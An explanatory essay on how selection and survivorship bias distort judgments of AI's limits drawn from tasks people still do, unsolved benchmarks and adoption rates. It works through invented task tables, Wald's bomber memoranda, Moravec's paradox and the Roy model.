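# Selection bias in judging AI's limits from the tasks humans still do

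## What the inference claims and which quantities it confuses

Selection bias is the error of treating a selected set of cases as if it represented all the cases of interest. Judgments about the limits of artificial intelligence are prone to it because they usually rely on the work that people still do, the tests that no AI system has passed, or the jobs where firms have not brought AI in. These sets have all been selected in some way, often because AI's earlier successes removed the easier items. They carry information about what AI cannot do, but they are not a representative sample of tasks, and treating them as one can lead to large errors.

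### Three forms of the inference

In its simplest form, the inference is that AI cannot do a task because people still do it. People still authorize drug refills, for example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matched a list of US occupational tasks against records of how its customers use Claude and found no instance of Claude authorizing a refill. Yet Eloundou and colleagues had rated this task in 2023 as one that a language model alone could make at least twice as fast, and Anthropic thinks the rating looks correct. Representing clients in court is harder to classify. Anthropic lists it among the tasks AI cannot do, but courts generally hear only licensed lawyers or the parties themselves, so people would keep this task even if an AI system could argue the case well.

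Another form of the inference is that AI lacks an ability because a benchmark for it is unsolved. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring a system's answers, usually as a percentage. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported that leading models completed fewer than 10% of its tasks, and concluded that the frontier of model intelligence "cannot yet deliver complete legal work product". Dubach, in *The Impossible Backhand*, made a similar inference from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions whose makers had removed those that existing models could answer. In February 2026 the top model in Dubach's ranking scored 37.5%, while human experts averaged roughly 90%. Dubach took the 53-point gap as evidence that AI remained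 far behind.

The last form of the inference concludes that AI does not work for X from the fact that firms do not use it for X. It is often applied to AI agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, such as opening a document or running code, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished. On Harvey's benchmark, an agent typically reads the client's files, analyses them and writes a draft, which it sometimes checks and revises. Technology companies had predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport noted that they had not, and concluded that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the industry had promised. Newport's argument also relies on what people in the field said about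 the technology.

### Capability, measured performance and deployment

"AI can do this" may refer to any of three quantities. *Capability* is what an AI system can do on a task with suitable tools, instructions and budget. *Measured performance* is what a system achieved in a particular test, which may fall short of its capability. *Deployment* is the use of AI for the task in ordinary work.

Psychologists have long separated the first two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this separation to Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. A child may fail a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer the highest probability. Passing a single test does not establish a capacity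 either. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that computers beat the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a game that looks similar.

Evaluators could in principle measure capability rather than raw scores, but few do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) says that measuring capability requires a good understanding of how much each test item demands of the system and how that demand affects the result. *Position* (2025) criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining the term.

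Drafting a contract is a good task on which to see the three come apart, because all of them have left some evidence.

Measured performance varies by tool. LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. LawNext (2025) reported that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best tool and 44% for the weakest. Someone who had tried only one of those two tools, on the same tasks in the same month, would have concluded that AI drafts better or worse than lawyers depending on which one it was.

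The marking rule matters as much as the choice of tool. Harvey's benchmark covers longer jobs, such as reading a target company's contracts before an acquisition and reporting which ones a change of owner would affect. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, an outside run of that benchmark from November 2026. It met 96.3% of the individual marking criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. A task counts as passed only if every criterion is met, so small errors compound. If a task had 35 criteria and errors fell on them independently, a 96.3% chance of meeting each one would give a 0.963^35, or about 27%, chance of passing the task. The same model scores 88.3% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a test of legal reasoning. There are therefore at least three published answers to how good this model is at law, and a sceptic and an enthusiast can each accurately quote the one that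 suits them.

Scores also depend on the set-up. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is another outside version of the test, with its own marking. On it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 8.1% at medium reasoning effort, 13.3% at high effort and 15.0% at the maximum. Astra for Law, an OpenAI system with a built-in legal search index, scores 20.8%. If capability means what a system can do with suitable tools and budget, the 8.1% is a poor estimate of it. Some failures were also caused by the test itself. Vals AI notes that Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no system could have met, and under all-or-nothing marking one such criterion makes every system fail the whole task.

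Deployment figures are different again, and they depend on whether a survey counts lawyers or firms. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports the share of individual lawyers surveyed who use AI at work. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas. Both figures cover legal work in general, so the share for contract drafting alone could be higher or lower. A survey described by LawNext (2026) suggests what holds firms back. Respondents named data security (46%), ethical concerns (42%), legal privilege (39%) and lack of trust in the results (39%) as significant barriers. Only the lack of trust concerns how well the tools work, and it reflects lawyers' opinions rather than measured performance.

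We can't observe the capability directly, but the best result in a fair test gives a lower bound. In September 2025, the best AI tool could produce a reliable draft on at least 73% of tasks like those 30. We can only infer how far the true share exceeded 73%, and the adoption figures hardly help.

### A hundred tasks

Invented numbers make the size of the error easier to see. Suppose a line of work consists of 100 tasks. AI can do 70, and firms have given it 50 of those. People do the remaining 50 tasks.

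| | Firms have handed over | People still do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| AI cannot do | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 100 tasks are the *target population*, the full set of tasks that a claim about AI covers. The *capability frontier* is the boundary between tasks that the best available AI can do and tasks that it cannot, and it separates the 70 from the 30. The *selection rule* determines which tasks we observe. Here the rule is "people still do it", which divides the tasks differently, into two groups of 50.

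Two people now estimate what share of all the tasks AI can do from the *remaining tasks*, the 50 that people do. One assumes that AI can do none of these and estimates 50%. The other tests AI on all 50, finds that it succeeds on 20, and reports 40%. The true figure is 70%. Testing made the estimate worse because the test, though accurate, covered only the tasks left after firms had removed 50 that AI could do.

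The general rule is short. Write c for the share of tasks that AI can do and d for the share that firms have handed over, and assume that AI really can do everything in d. (Firms sometimes hand over work that AI does badly, which breaks the assumption.) Reading all the remaining tasks as impossible gives an estimate of d. Testing AI on the remaining tasks gives (c − d)/(1 − d). With c fixed at 70%, the two estimates move in opposite directions as deployment grows:

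| Share handed over | Estimate from reading the rest as impossible | Estimate from testing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% |

The assumption that AI cannot do the tasks people still do is least accurate when a technology is new and hardly anyone uses it. Tests on the remaining tasks underestimate AI's overall ability most when adoption is nearly complete, but a tester can correct for this by counting the tasks AI has already taken over. If AI has taken over half the tasks and can do all of those, and it can do 40% of the other half, then it can do 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% of all tasks. The correction requires knowing how many tasks the selection rule removed and how well AI does them, and neither can be learned from the remaining tasks.

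Real data rarely fit the table this neatly. For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts the share of tasks that language models could in theory speed up at 94%, and the share that Claude covers in actual use at 33%. These figures are not c and d. The 94% is based on ratings from early 2023 and counts tasks where a model could double a worker's speed, which is a looser standard than doing the task. The 33% leaves out every other company's models. The two figures do show that use falls far short of what the raters thought feasible. A reader who took the uncovered 67% as a measure of what AI cannot do would be repeating the 50% mistake on a larger scale.

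### Existence, share and trend

How much harm selection does depends on what someone claims. They might claim that some task is beyond AI (an existence claim), that 30% of tasks are (a share claim), or that this share is shrinking by a certain number of percentage points a year (a trend claim).

Selection bias does the least damage to the claim that some tasks are beyond AI. In the example, 30 tasks really are beyond AI, and people still do all 30. They make up 60% of the remaining tasks but only 30% of the whole, so a true limit is easier to find among the remaining tasks. Any one of these may well be beyond AI, but the fact that people still do it is only weak evidence, since the inference would be wrong for 20 of the 50. Showing that AI cannot do a task requires giving AI a proper attempt at it. One drafting task in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study required details from a template, a term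 sheet, emails and a screenshot. The human lawyer got the company's particulars right, while every AI draft had them incomplete or wrong. That is decent evidence of a limit of those 13 tools in September 2025, but not of how common such tasks are or what later models can do.

A claim about the share of tasks AI can do must be based on the whole target population, and the 50% and 40% errors distort such claims. The share also means little unless the claim specifies which tasks count and how good the work must be. Fortune (2026) reported MIT researchers' estimate that most AI models will manage between 80% and 95% of text-based tasks by 2029 at a "minimally sufficient" standard. Including tasks that aren't text-based would change the population, and requiring excellent work would change the percentage. Claims about contract work need the same detail, because the work may be a first draft of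 one clause or an entire negotiation. *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks to cover drafting, review and negotiation, and a score on one of these kinds of work may not carry over to the others.

Claims about trends are the most fragile, because firms can change which tasks they leave to humans while AI's abilities are also changing. If AI goes from being able to do 70 of 100 tasks to 80, while firms go from handing over 50 to handing over 70, then AI can do 10 of the 30 tasks that remain. Its score on the remaining work falls from 40% to 33%, although AI got better. If firms had handed over nothing new, the score would have risen from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points when the true gain was 10. Adoption figures are also misleading. According to Blake, the share of larger US law firms that had fully implemented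 generative AI rose from 11% to 28% in a year, but this doesn't show that AI became two and a half times as good at law.

Benchmarks have the same problem when their makers revise them. The best score on Harvey's test rose from 7.1% in May 2026, when Grupen and colleagues published their first results, to 14.2% in July, in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and 27.1% in November, in the Vals AI version. The tools, the judges and some of the criteria changed along the way, so the rise reflects both better models and a different test. Comparing models on the same version is safer. On the current Artificial Analysis version, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra from September 2026 scores 8.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra from November scores 15.0%. The improvement is real and quick, but two models from one company are not enough to estimate its rate.

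## Survivorship: what a filtered set of cases can and cannot show

Both wrong estimates in the 100-task example came from looking only at the tasks that firms had not handed over to AI. This is survivorship bias, a selection bias that arises because we see only the cases that passed some filter. In finance, companies that fail drop out of the share data. Most of them did badly beforehand, so the remaining companies make past returns look too high, as *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) explains. With AI, the bias usually makes performance look too low, because the tasks that drop out are mostly ones that AI does well.

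The best-known case concerns bombers in the Second World War. The popular version leaves out the most useful part, which is how much the statistician Abraham Wald had to assume before he could infer anything about the lost planes from the surviving ones.

### Wald's missing planes

Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which worked on problems for the US military. Around 1943 he wrote the eight memoranda that make up *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). He wanted to know how likely a hit was to bring a plane down. He assumed he would know how many planes had flown and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but nothing about the other planes except that they had not come back.

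In his first example, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The returning planes have 102 hits in total, none of them fatal. Anyone who looked only at these planes might conclude that enemy fire was harmless.

Wald got around this by imagining that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Suppose that a plane survives each real hit with probability q, however many it has already taken. A plane then survives two hits with probability q². If 20 planes came back with two hits, about 20/q² planes would have come back with two hits from dummy bullets. The same reasoning works for the other groups. Suppose also that only enemy fire brings planes down, so that all 20 lost planes had taken at least one hit. Then 80 planes took hits in total, and the groups must add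 up to 80:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane. Without seeing any of the 20 lost planes, Wald could also work out that about 12 went down on their first hit and about 5 on their second.

Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego used the same example in their 1984 guide to the memoranda, *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*. The mathematician Casselman follows their account in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and points out how much the result depends on assuming that every hit has the same survival probability, q. If the probability can differ from hit to hit, there is one equation with five unknowns, and many answers fit. Wald also tried the weaker assumption that earlier hits never make a plane tougher, which gave him limits on the probabilities instead of exact values. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the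 Planes*, sees this as a forerunner of the modern practice of reporting bounds when the data don't determine a single number.

Wald showed that the holes in returning planes are not enough to determine where planes get hit. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the holes would look the same either way. To choose between these explanations, Wald needed to know how hits were spread over all the planes, including the lost ones. He suggested getting this from the known scatter of the guns, or from firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they struck.

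His worked example assumes that hits fall on each part in proportion to its area. This time 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 holes between them, and a plane's chance of surviving an average hit is 0.85.

| Part | Share of the plane's area | Holes on returning planes | Share of holes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
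| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

Wald calculated the last column by dividing each part's share of the holes by its share of all hits, then multiplying by the average chance of survival. For the engines this is (0.193/0.269) × 0.85 = 0.61, so a plane hit there had a 39% chance of going down. The fuselage had twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit on the engines was nearly eight times as likely to be fatal.

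The result depends on the assumption about where hits land. If enemy fire had struck the engines only 19% of the time, the same 39 holes would mean that engines were no more vulnerable than the average part.

In the legend, the generals want to put armour where the holes are, and Wald tells them to put it where the holes aren't. Casselman found very little evidence for this scene, and the numbers in Wald's examples are hypothetical. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, so the mistake was probably real. Casselman also says that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. That is not quite right, because Wald wrote in the last memorandum that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". In another version of the legend, the hero is the British physicist Patrick Blackett.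 The LessWrong post *examine your assumptions* reports an unsuccessful search for that incident.

The same post describes a later case, from a textbook on aircraft survivability. F-4 jets that survived combat had no holes in the narrowest part of the tail. Hydraulic lines for the tail controls ran close together there, so one hit could cut all of them. Engineers moved the lines apart and added no armour. They could tell from the missing holes where to look, but they had to open up the tail to learn what was wrong.

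### From planes to tasks

In the AI version of this example, which is easy to get backwards, AI corresponds to the enemy guns, and a plane that goes down is a task that AI takes over. The planes that took off are the target population, and the returning planes are the remaining tasks. The holes are whatever traits we notice in those tasks, such as a need for confidential papers.

Wald's formula also applies to the 100 tasks, of which AI can do 70 and firms have handed over 50. If 40 of the 100 tasks involve confidential papers, and 30 of the 50 that people still do involve them, then confidential tasks make up 40% of the whole but 60% of what remains. The share of confidential tasks that people still do is therefore (0.6/0.4) × 50% = 75%, compared with 33% for the other tasks. Firms have clearly automated a smaller share of the confidential work, and a reader might conclude that AI is worse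 at it.

At least two different situations would produce these figures:

| | Confidential tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 40 | 60 |
| Firms have handed over | 10 | 40 |
| People still do | 30 | 20 |
| AI can do, if AI is bad at confidential work | 10 | 60 |
| AI can do, if firms are cautious | 28 | 42 |

If AI is bad at confidential work, it can do a quarter of those tasks and all of the others. If firms are cautious, AI can do 70% of each kind, and firms simply hold back the confidential papers. In both cases AI can do 70 tasks in total and people are left with the same 50, so studying the list of those 50 can't tell us which situation we are in. Wald faced the same problem with the two areas, and he could solve it partly because he assumed that enemy fire caused every loss. The matching assumption here would be that a task remains only because AI can't do it, which is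 often false. The remaining tasks therefore reflect the filter (what firms trust, permit and have got round to) as well as what AI can do.

Survivorship bias is often avoidable when judging AI. Wald needed many assumptions because he could not examine the lost planes, but anyone with access to a remaining task can usually give it to an AI system and see what happens. In the example, AI would succeed at none of the 30 remaining confidential tasks if it were bad at such work, and at 18 if firms were merely cautious, so testing it on all 30 would show which explanation is right. We can also examine the tasks that have dropped out, because the people who now use AI for them can check the results.

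Researchers can't always avoid working from a filtered set of cases. A firm that bars AI from its clients' papers may also refuse to allow a test on them. When a whole class of tasks goes untried, researchers, like Wald, need assumptions, such as those behind James Heckman's correction for cases that are never tried. Wald at least knew exactly how many planes had taken off, whereas nobody has a complete list of the tasks in an economy. The share of tasks with a given trait also depends on how finely someone divides the work.

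Evidence about AI's limits can also go out of date quickly. Evidence about a bomber's engines still holds a week later if the guns are the same, but a task that every AI system failed in January may be tried on a much stronger one by June. Reports that AI failed a test, or that people still do a task, should therefore include the date.

### How selection creates a false pattern

In the examples so far, the filter distorted a proportion, such as how much AI can do or how often a hit is fatal. A filter can also make two unrelated traits correlate among the cases that pass it. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Two unrelated diseases can look linked if a researcher studies only hospital patients, because a patient without one disease must be there for some other reason, which may be the second disease.

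The philosopher Huw Price gives an even simpler example in *Retrieving the Baby* (2026). He compares the decimal digits of two numbers, such as π and *e*, position by position. If odd and even digits turn up equally often in each number, and independently, knowing that one digit is odd tells you nothing about the other. But if you discard every position where both digits are odd, any odd digit that remains must be paired with an even one. The correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) goes from 0 to −0.5, although the digits themselves haven't changed.

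When two things both influence whether a case gets through a filter, they will usually seem related if you look only at the cases that got through. Price classes survivorship bias as one form of this effect.

This may explain one of the most popular generalizations about AI, Moravec's paradox. As people now use the phrase, it means that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

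The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026 that the pattern comes from the choice of examples. Nobody has ever tested it, according to Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A test would need a sample of tasks, each with a rating for how hard it is for people and for AI, and the result would depend on which tasks went in. Narayanan sorts tasks into four quadrants:

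- Some are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is. Programmers deal with thousands of these and nobody makes a fuss about them.
- Some are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. There is little progress to report, so these get little attention too.
- Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, fascinate researchers because people prove every day that the skill is possible.
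- Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, attract investment because they make people more productive.

If people discuss only the last two groups, they will see a strong negative relationship whether or not one exists.

Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Put 25 tasks in each quadrant. Half the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for AI, and so are half the tasks that are hard for people. The correlation is 0. Now suppose that people keep talking about all the tasks in the two interesting quadrants but about only 5 from each of the dull ones:

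| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 5 (of 25) | 25 (of 25) |
| Hard for people | 25 (of 25) | 5 (of 25) |

For a table like this, with 30 tasks in every row and column, the correlation is (5 × 5 − 25 × 25)/(30 × 30), or about −0.67. Someone who learned about AI from these 60 tasks would expect five out of six tasks that are easy for people to be hard for AI, although the share across the full 100 is only half. A milder filter that keeps 15 tasks from each dull quadrant instead of 5 still gives a correlation of −0.25.

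An earlier post on the forum LessWrong made much the same argument but attributed the bias to memory instead of research interests. We expect single-digit arithmetic to be easy for a computer, so we forget about it when it is, and we remember the surprises. The post concluded that the two kinds of difficulty have little or no correlation.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, and Narayanan's argument has the same gap. Both show that we would probably hear about Moravec's pattern even if it were false, but not that it is false, because neither uses a fair sample of tasks. The 25 in each quadrant is only an assumption. The true correlation could be negative but weaker than the folklore suggests, or it could be positive. It's also not obvious what a fair sample would be, since one can make up endless tasks for any quadrant.

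Moravec thought the pattern was real and explained it by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle perception and movement have evolved over about a billion years, so these abilities feel effortless even though they require enormous computation. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because we are bad at it, but it may be simple for a machine.

Narayanan doubts this explanation as well. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in small closed worlds, such as a set of blocks to stack. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which people who cite the paradox consider hard for AI. Reasoning may also build on the older systems for perception and movement, in which case it isn't a separate and simpler skill.

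The two accounts could both be partly right. Moravec's gives a decent reason why perception needed so much more computing power than people expected in the 1980s, but much less reason to think the difficulty would last. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until, as Narayanan notes, people stopped citing it after systems became far better at recognizing objects around 2012 and 2013. This is another case of survivorship, because people stop citing a task they find easy once AI gets good at it, and the examples they still cite all support the rule.

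Narayanan's quadrants are provisional too. He put undeciphered scripts among the tasks that are hard for both humans and AI, but only "as far as anyone knows". A lack of progress is weak evidence if few people have tried a task with good tools. The scripts are also a set of survivors, because they are the ones human scholars have failed to read. That failure may not be much evidence of how hard they are for AI.

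### Selection by redefinition

In the examples so far, tasks disappear from view because firms hand them over to machines or people stop talking about them. Tasks can also disappear because people change what they are counting. In one version of this, which researchers call the AI effect, people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Early AI researchers worked on chess because they thought it was among the hardest and most distinctively human mental tasks. After computers beat the world's best players, it became common to say that chess was only calculation.

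The arithmetic is the same as for the remaining tasks, in an extreme form. If people list 100 tasks that they agree require intelligence, and strike each one off when AI masters it, AI will always score 0% on the current list, whether it can do 10 of the original 100 or 90. The statement "AI can't do anything that requires real intelligence" will be true every year but carry no information about AI. If people struck off only half of the tasks that AI had mastered, an AI system that could do 70 of the original 100 would score 35 out of 65, or 54%.

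People once thought that a machine would need a broad range of other abilities to play chess well. The 20-year wait for a comparable result at Go made clear that they were wrong, so it is reasonable to treat a win at chess as weaker evidence about what else a system can do. Chess should still be counted among the things AI can do. The same discovery should also change, at least a little, what we infer from a person's skill at the game, but people who dismiss a machine's success seldom think less of grandmasters.

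A critic can avoid this selection bias by listing the tasks before seeing the results and keeping them all in the total, even when adding new ones. Some benchmark makers deliberately drop the questions that existing models answer correctly, which makes the test harder but biases its score in the same way.

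## Why people keep doing tasks that AI can do

In the 100-task example, people still do 20 tasks that AI could do. Firms can have good reasons to leave these tasks to people, and the more often they do, the less we can infer about AI's limits from the tasks that remain. Economists have studied this kind of sorting since 1951, when A. D. Roy asked how workers end up in one trade rather than another.

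### Hunters and fishermen

Roy imagined a village with two trades, hunting rabbits and catching fish. As Taber explains in *The Roy Model* (2015), each villager knows how much they would catch in either trade, multiplies it by the price, and takes the trade that pays more. Nothing else goes into the basic model. You might expect the best hunters to hunt, but they don't always. Suppose a rabbit sells for $2 and a fish for $1:

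| | Rabbits a day | Fish a day | Pay from hunting | Pay from fishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 30 | $20 | $30 | Fishing |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | $16 | $12 | Hunting |
| Cal | 6 | 5 | $12 | $5 | Hunting |

Ann is the best hunter in the village, but she fishes. The other two villagers hunt and catch an average of seven rabbits each per day. If all three hunted, the average would be eight. If the price of fish doubled, Ben would switch to fishing too, and only the worst hunter would still hunt.

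Taber shows that the better hunters tend to fish when people who are good at one trade are nearly always good at the other and skill at fishing varies more. If the two skills were unrelated, the better hunters would tend to hunt. Villagers choose by comparative advantage, meaning how much better they are at one trade than at the other, given the prices. Ann would catch six times as many fish as Cal but less than twice as many rabbits, so the fact that she doesn't hunt is no evidence that she hunts badly.

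The model's more detailed predictions depend on how skills vary across people. Roy assumed that the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the main results hold for a wider family of distributions. Nobody knows whether AI's abilities across tasks fit that family, so the model is more useful here for its logic than for numerical predictions.

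### When a firm hands over a task

To apply the model to AI, put tasks in the place of villagers, and let "done by a person" and "done by AI" be the two trades. A firm sends each task wherever it gets more value, but moving a task costs something. Economists had the same problem when they applied Roy's model to migration. In their models, as *The influence of skill-based policies on the immigrant selection process* describes, migrants compare what each country offers them after subtracting the cost of the move. For AI, a firm hands over a task only if

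gain from using AI > switching + checking + liability + regulation

A firm's gain from switching to AI is how much more it gets from AI's work than from a person's, after paying for each. The costs of switching include buying the software, connecting it to the firm's files and changing procedures. Firms mostly pay these once, while checking and liability costs recur with every piece of work. A regulation may require extra paperwork, or it may forbid using AI, in which case no gain is large enough to justify switching.

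Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to draft a contract and costs the firm $100 an hour. An AI tool drafts it equally well for $5, but the lawyer spends an hour checking the draft. The firm's insurer doesn't cover mistakes in AI drafts, which adds an expected $50 per contract. The firm therefore saves $200 − $5 − $100 − $50 = $45 per contract. If switching costs $9,000, the firm recovers that after 200 contracts. A firm that drafts 500 a year recovers it in about five months. One that drafts 20 a year would need ten years, so it will sensibly keep drafting by hand, even though the tool would work just as well there.

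Now suppose that checking takes an hour and a half. The firm loses $5 on every contract, so the tool isn't worthwhile at any volume of work. The cost of checking is the hardest to interpret. The lawyer may check so carefully because the tool often makes mistakes, which is a limit of the AI, or because she has no track record showing that mistakes are rare.

### Keeping a task that AI does better

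People may keep a task even if AI does it better and none of these costs apply. Suppose a firm has a fixed number of hours a week on a powerful AI system, and one employee:

| In one hour | Security flaws found | Customer emails answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6 | 60 |
| Employee | 1 | 30 |

Suppose a firm's AI system is better than its employee at both answering emails and finding security flaws. The AI could answer each week's 600 emails in 10 hours, but it could find 60 security flaws in that time. The employee needs 20 hours to answer the emails, and would find only 20 flaws in that time. The firm therefore finds 40 more flaws a week by giving her the emails. A visitor who saw her answering them might conclude that AI can't do it, when it would be twice as fast.

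This only applies while AI time is scarce. If the firm could cheaply buy more hours, it would use AI for both jobs. Software is easy to copy, so I expect scarcity to explain little about ordinary chatbots and more about systems that need a lot of computing power or a physical machine. Robotaxis are a clear example. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A car that is busy in Phoenix can't carry anyone in a sixteenth city, so people driving themselves there is very little evidence of what the cars can or can't do.

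### How strong the evidence is

We can now work out how likely it is that AI cannot do a task, given that people still do it. Let p be the share of tasks that AI can do, and d the share *of those* that firms have handed over. (In the earlier table, d was a share of all tasks. Here it is 50 out of 70, or 71%.) Assume that firms never hand over a task that AI cannot do. People then still do all of the infeasible tasks, 1 − p, and also the feasible ones that firms have held back, p(1 − d). Together these make 1 − pd, so the chance that a remaining task is beyond AI is

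(1 − p)/(1 − pd)

In the 100-task example this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If firms had handed over 65 of the 70 feasible tasks, it would be 0.3/0.35, or 86%. Other values give very different answers:

| Share AI can do (p) | 10% of those handed over | 50% handed over | 90% handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 70% | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 53% |

Learning that people still do a task multiplies the odds that AI can't do it by 1/(1 − d). The odds double if firms have handed over half of the feasible tasks, go up tenfold if they have handed over 90%, and don't change if they have handed over none. In the bottom right corner of the table, firms have adopted AI almost everywhere it works, but a remaining task is still only slightly more likely than not to be beyond AI, because so few tasks were beyond it to begin with.

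The assumption that firms never give AI an infeasible task is false, but the resulting error is often small here. If firms in the example also gave AI 3 of the 30 tasks it cannot do, people would be left with 47 tasks, 27 of them infeasible. The chance that a remaining task is infeasible would fall from 60% to 57%.

I think it matters more that the share of tasks firms have handed over differs between older and newer AI abilities. Firms need time to adopt AI, so they have handed over fewer of the tasks it learned to do recently. Suppose AI can do 70 of 100 tasks. It has been able to do 50 of them for years, and firms have handed over 48 of those. It learned the other 20 in the past year, and firms have handed over 2. A year ago, 50 of the 100 tasks were beyond AI, and 30 still are, so a task picked at random from those 50 has a 60% chance of still being beyond AI. People still do 48 of the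 50, so learning that people do the chosen task raises that chance only to 30/48, or 62.5%. When AI is improving quickly, people argue most about the recently feasible tasks, and for these tasks continued human work is the weakest evidence that AI can't do them.

The tasks people still do are therefore strong evidence of AI's limits only where AI is easy to adopt, firms gain from adopting it, and they have had enough time to do so. Programming probably comes closest to meeting these conditions. A programmer can install a tool in minutes, test the code it writes, and undo the result if it fails. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of Google's new code. If programmers still do some kind of task by hand after two years of such tools, that is stronger evidence of a limit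 than the fact that people still authorize drug refills.

### Feasible and actual use in 2025 and 2026

The formula needs p and d, but neither has been measured directly. The closest available data come from Anthropic's March 2026 comparison of about 800 US occupations, the source of the 94% and 33% for computer and mathematical occupations. For feasibility, Anthropic used the double-speed ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, in which a task counts half if the speed-up would require extra software. For actual use, it counted a feasible task as covered if the task appeared often enough in work-related Claude traffic. It gave fully automated use full weight and use alongside a person half weight, then averaged across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

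Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage because their tasks hardly appeared in the data.

If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always worked alongside it, the half weight would put coverage at only 50%. That weighting is reasonable for measuring which jobs AI might displace, as Anthropic intended, but it makes the gap a poor guide to how many tasks involve AI at all.

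The "feasible" ratings are even more open to dispute. Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 judge tasks from short written descriptions, without testing a model on the actual work. A description such as "prepare reports" leaves out the missing data and the colleague who has to approve the result, so the ratings may be too generous. They may also be too strict by now, given their age. Yanatma (2026) nevertheless treats them as a measure of what AI can do, summing up the comparison in *How AI will reshape work* by writing that AI is "still far from reaching its theoretical potential".

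As a check on these ratings, Anthropic reports that 97% of the Claude use it observed was on tasks rated at least partly feasible. This gives only limited support for the ratings, because people use Claude heavily for coding, and the raters considered nearly all tasks in computer and mathematical occupations feasible. Even if people had picked among those tasks at random, nearly all of that use would have been on tasks rated feasible.

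The formula's result also depends on the value chosen for p. If the 33% were the share of all computing tasks that firms have handed over, 67% would remain. If AI can do 94% of all the tasks, then 0.06/0.67, or about 9%, of the remaining ones are beyond it. If AI can do 60%, the answer is 0.4/0.67, or about 60%. The usage data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine p, which is what we wanted to know.

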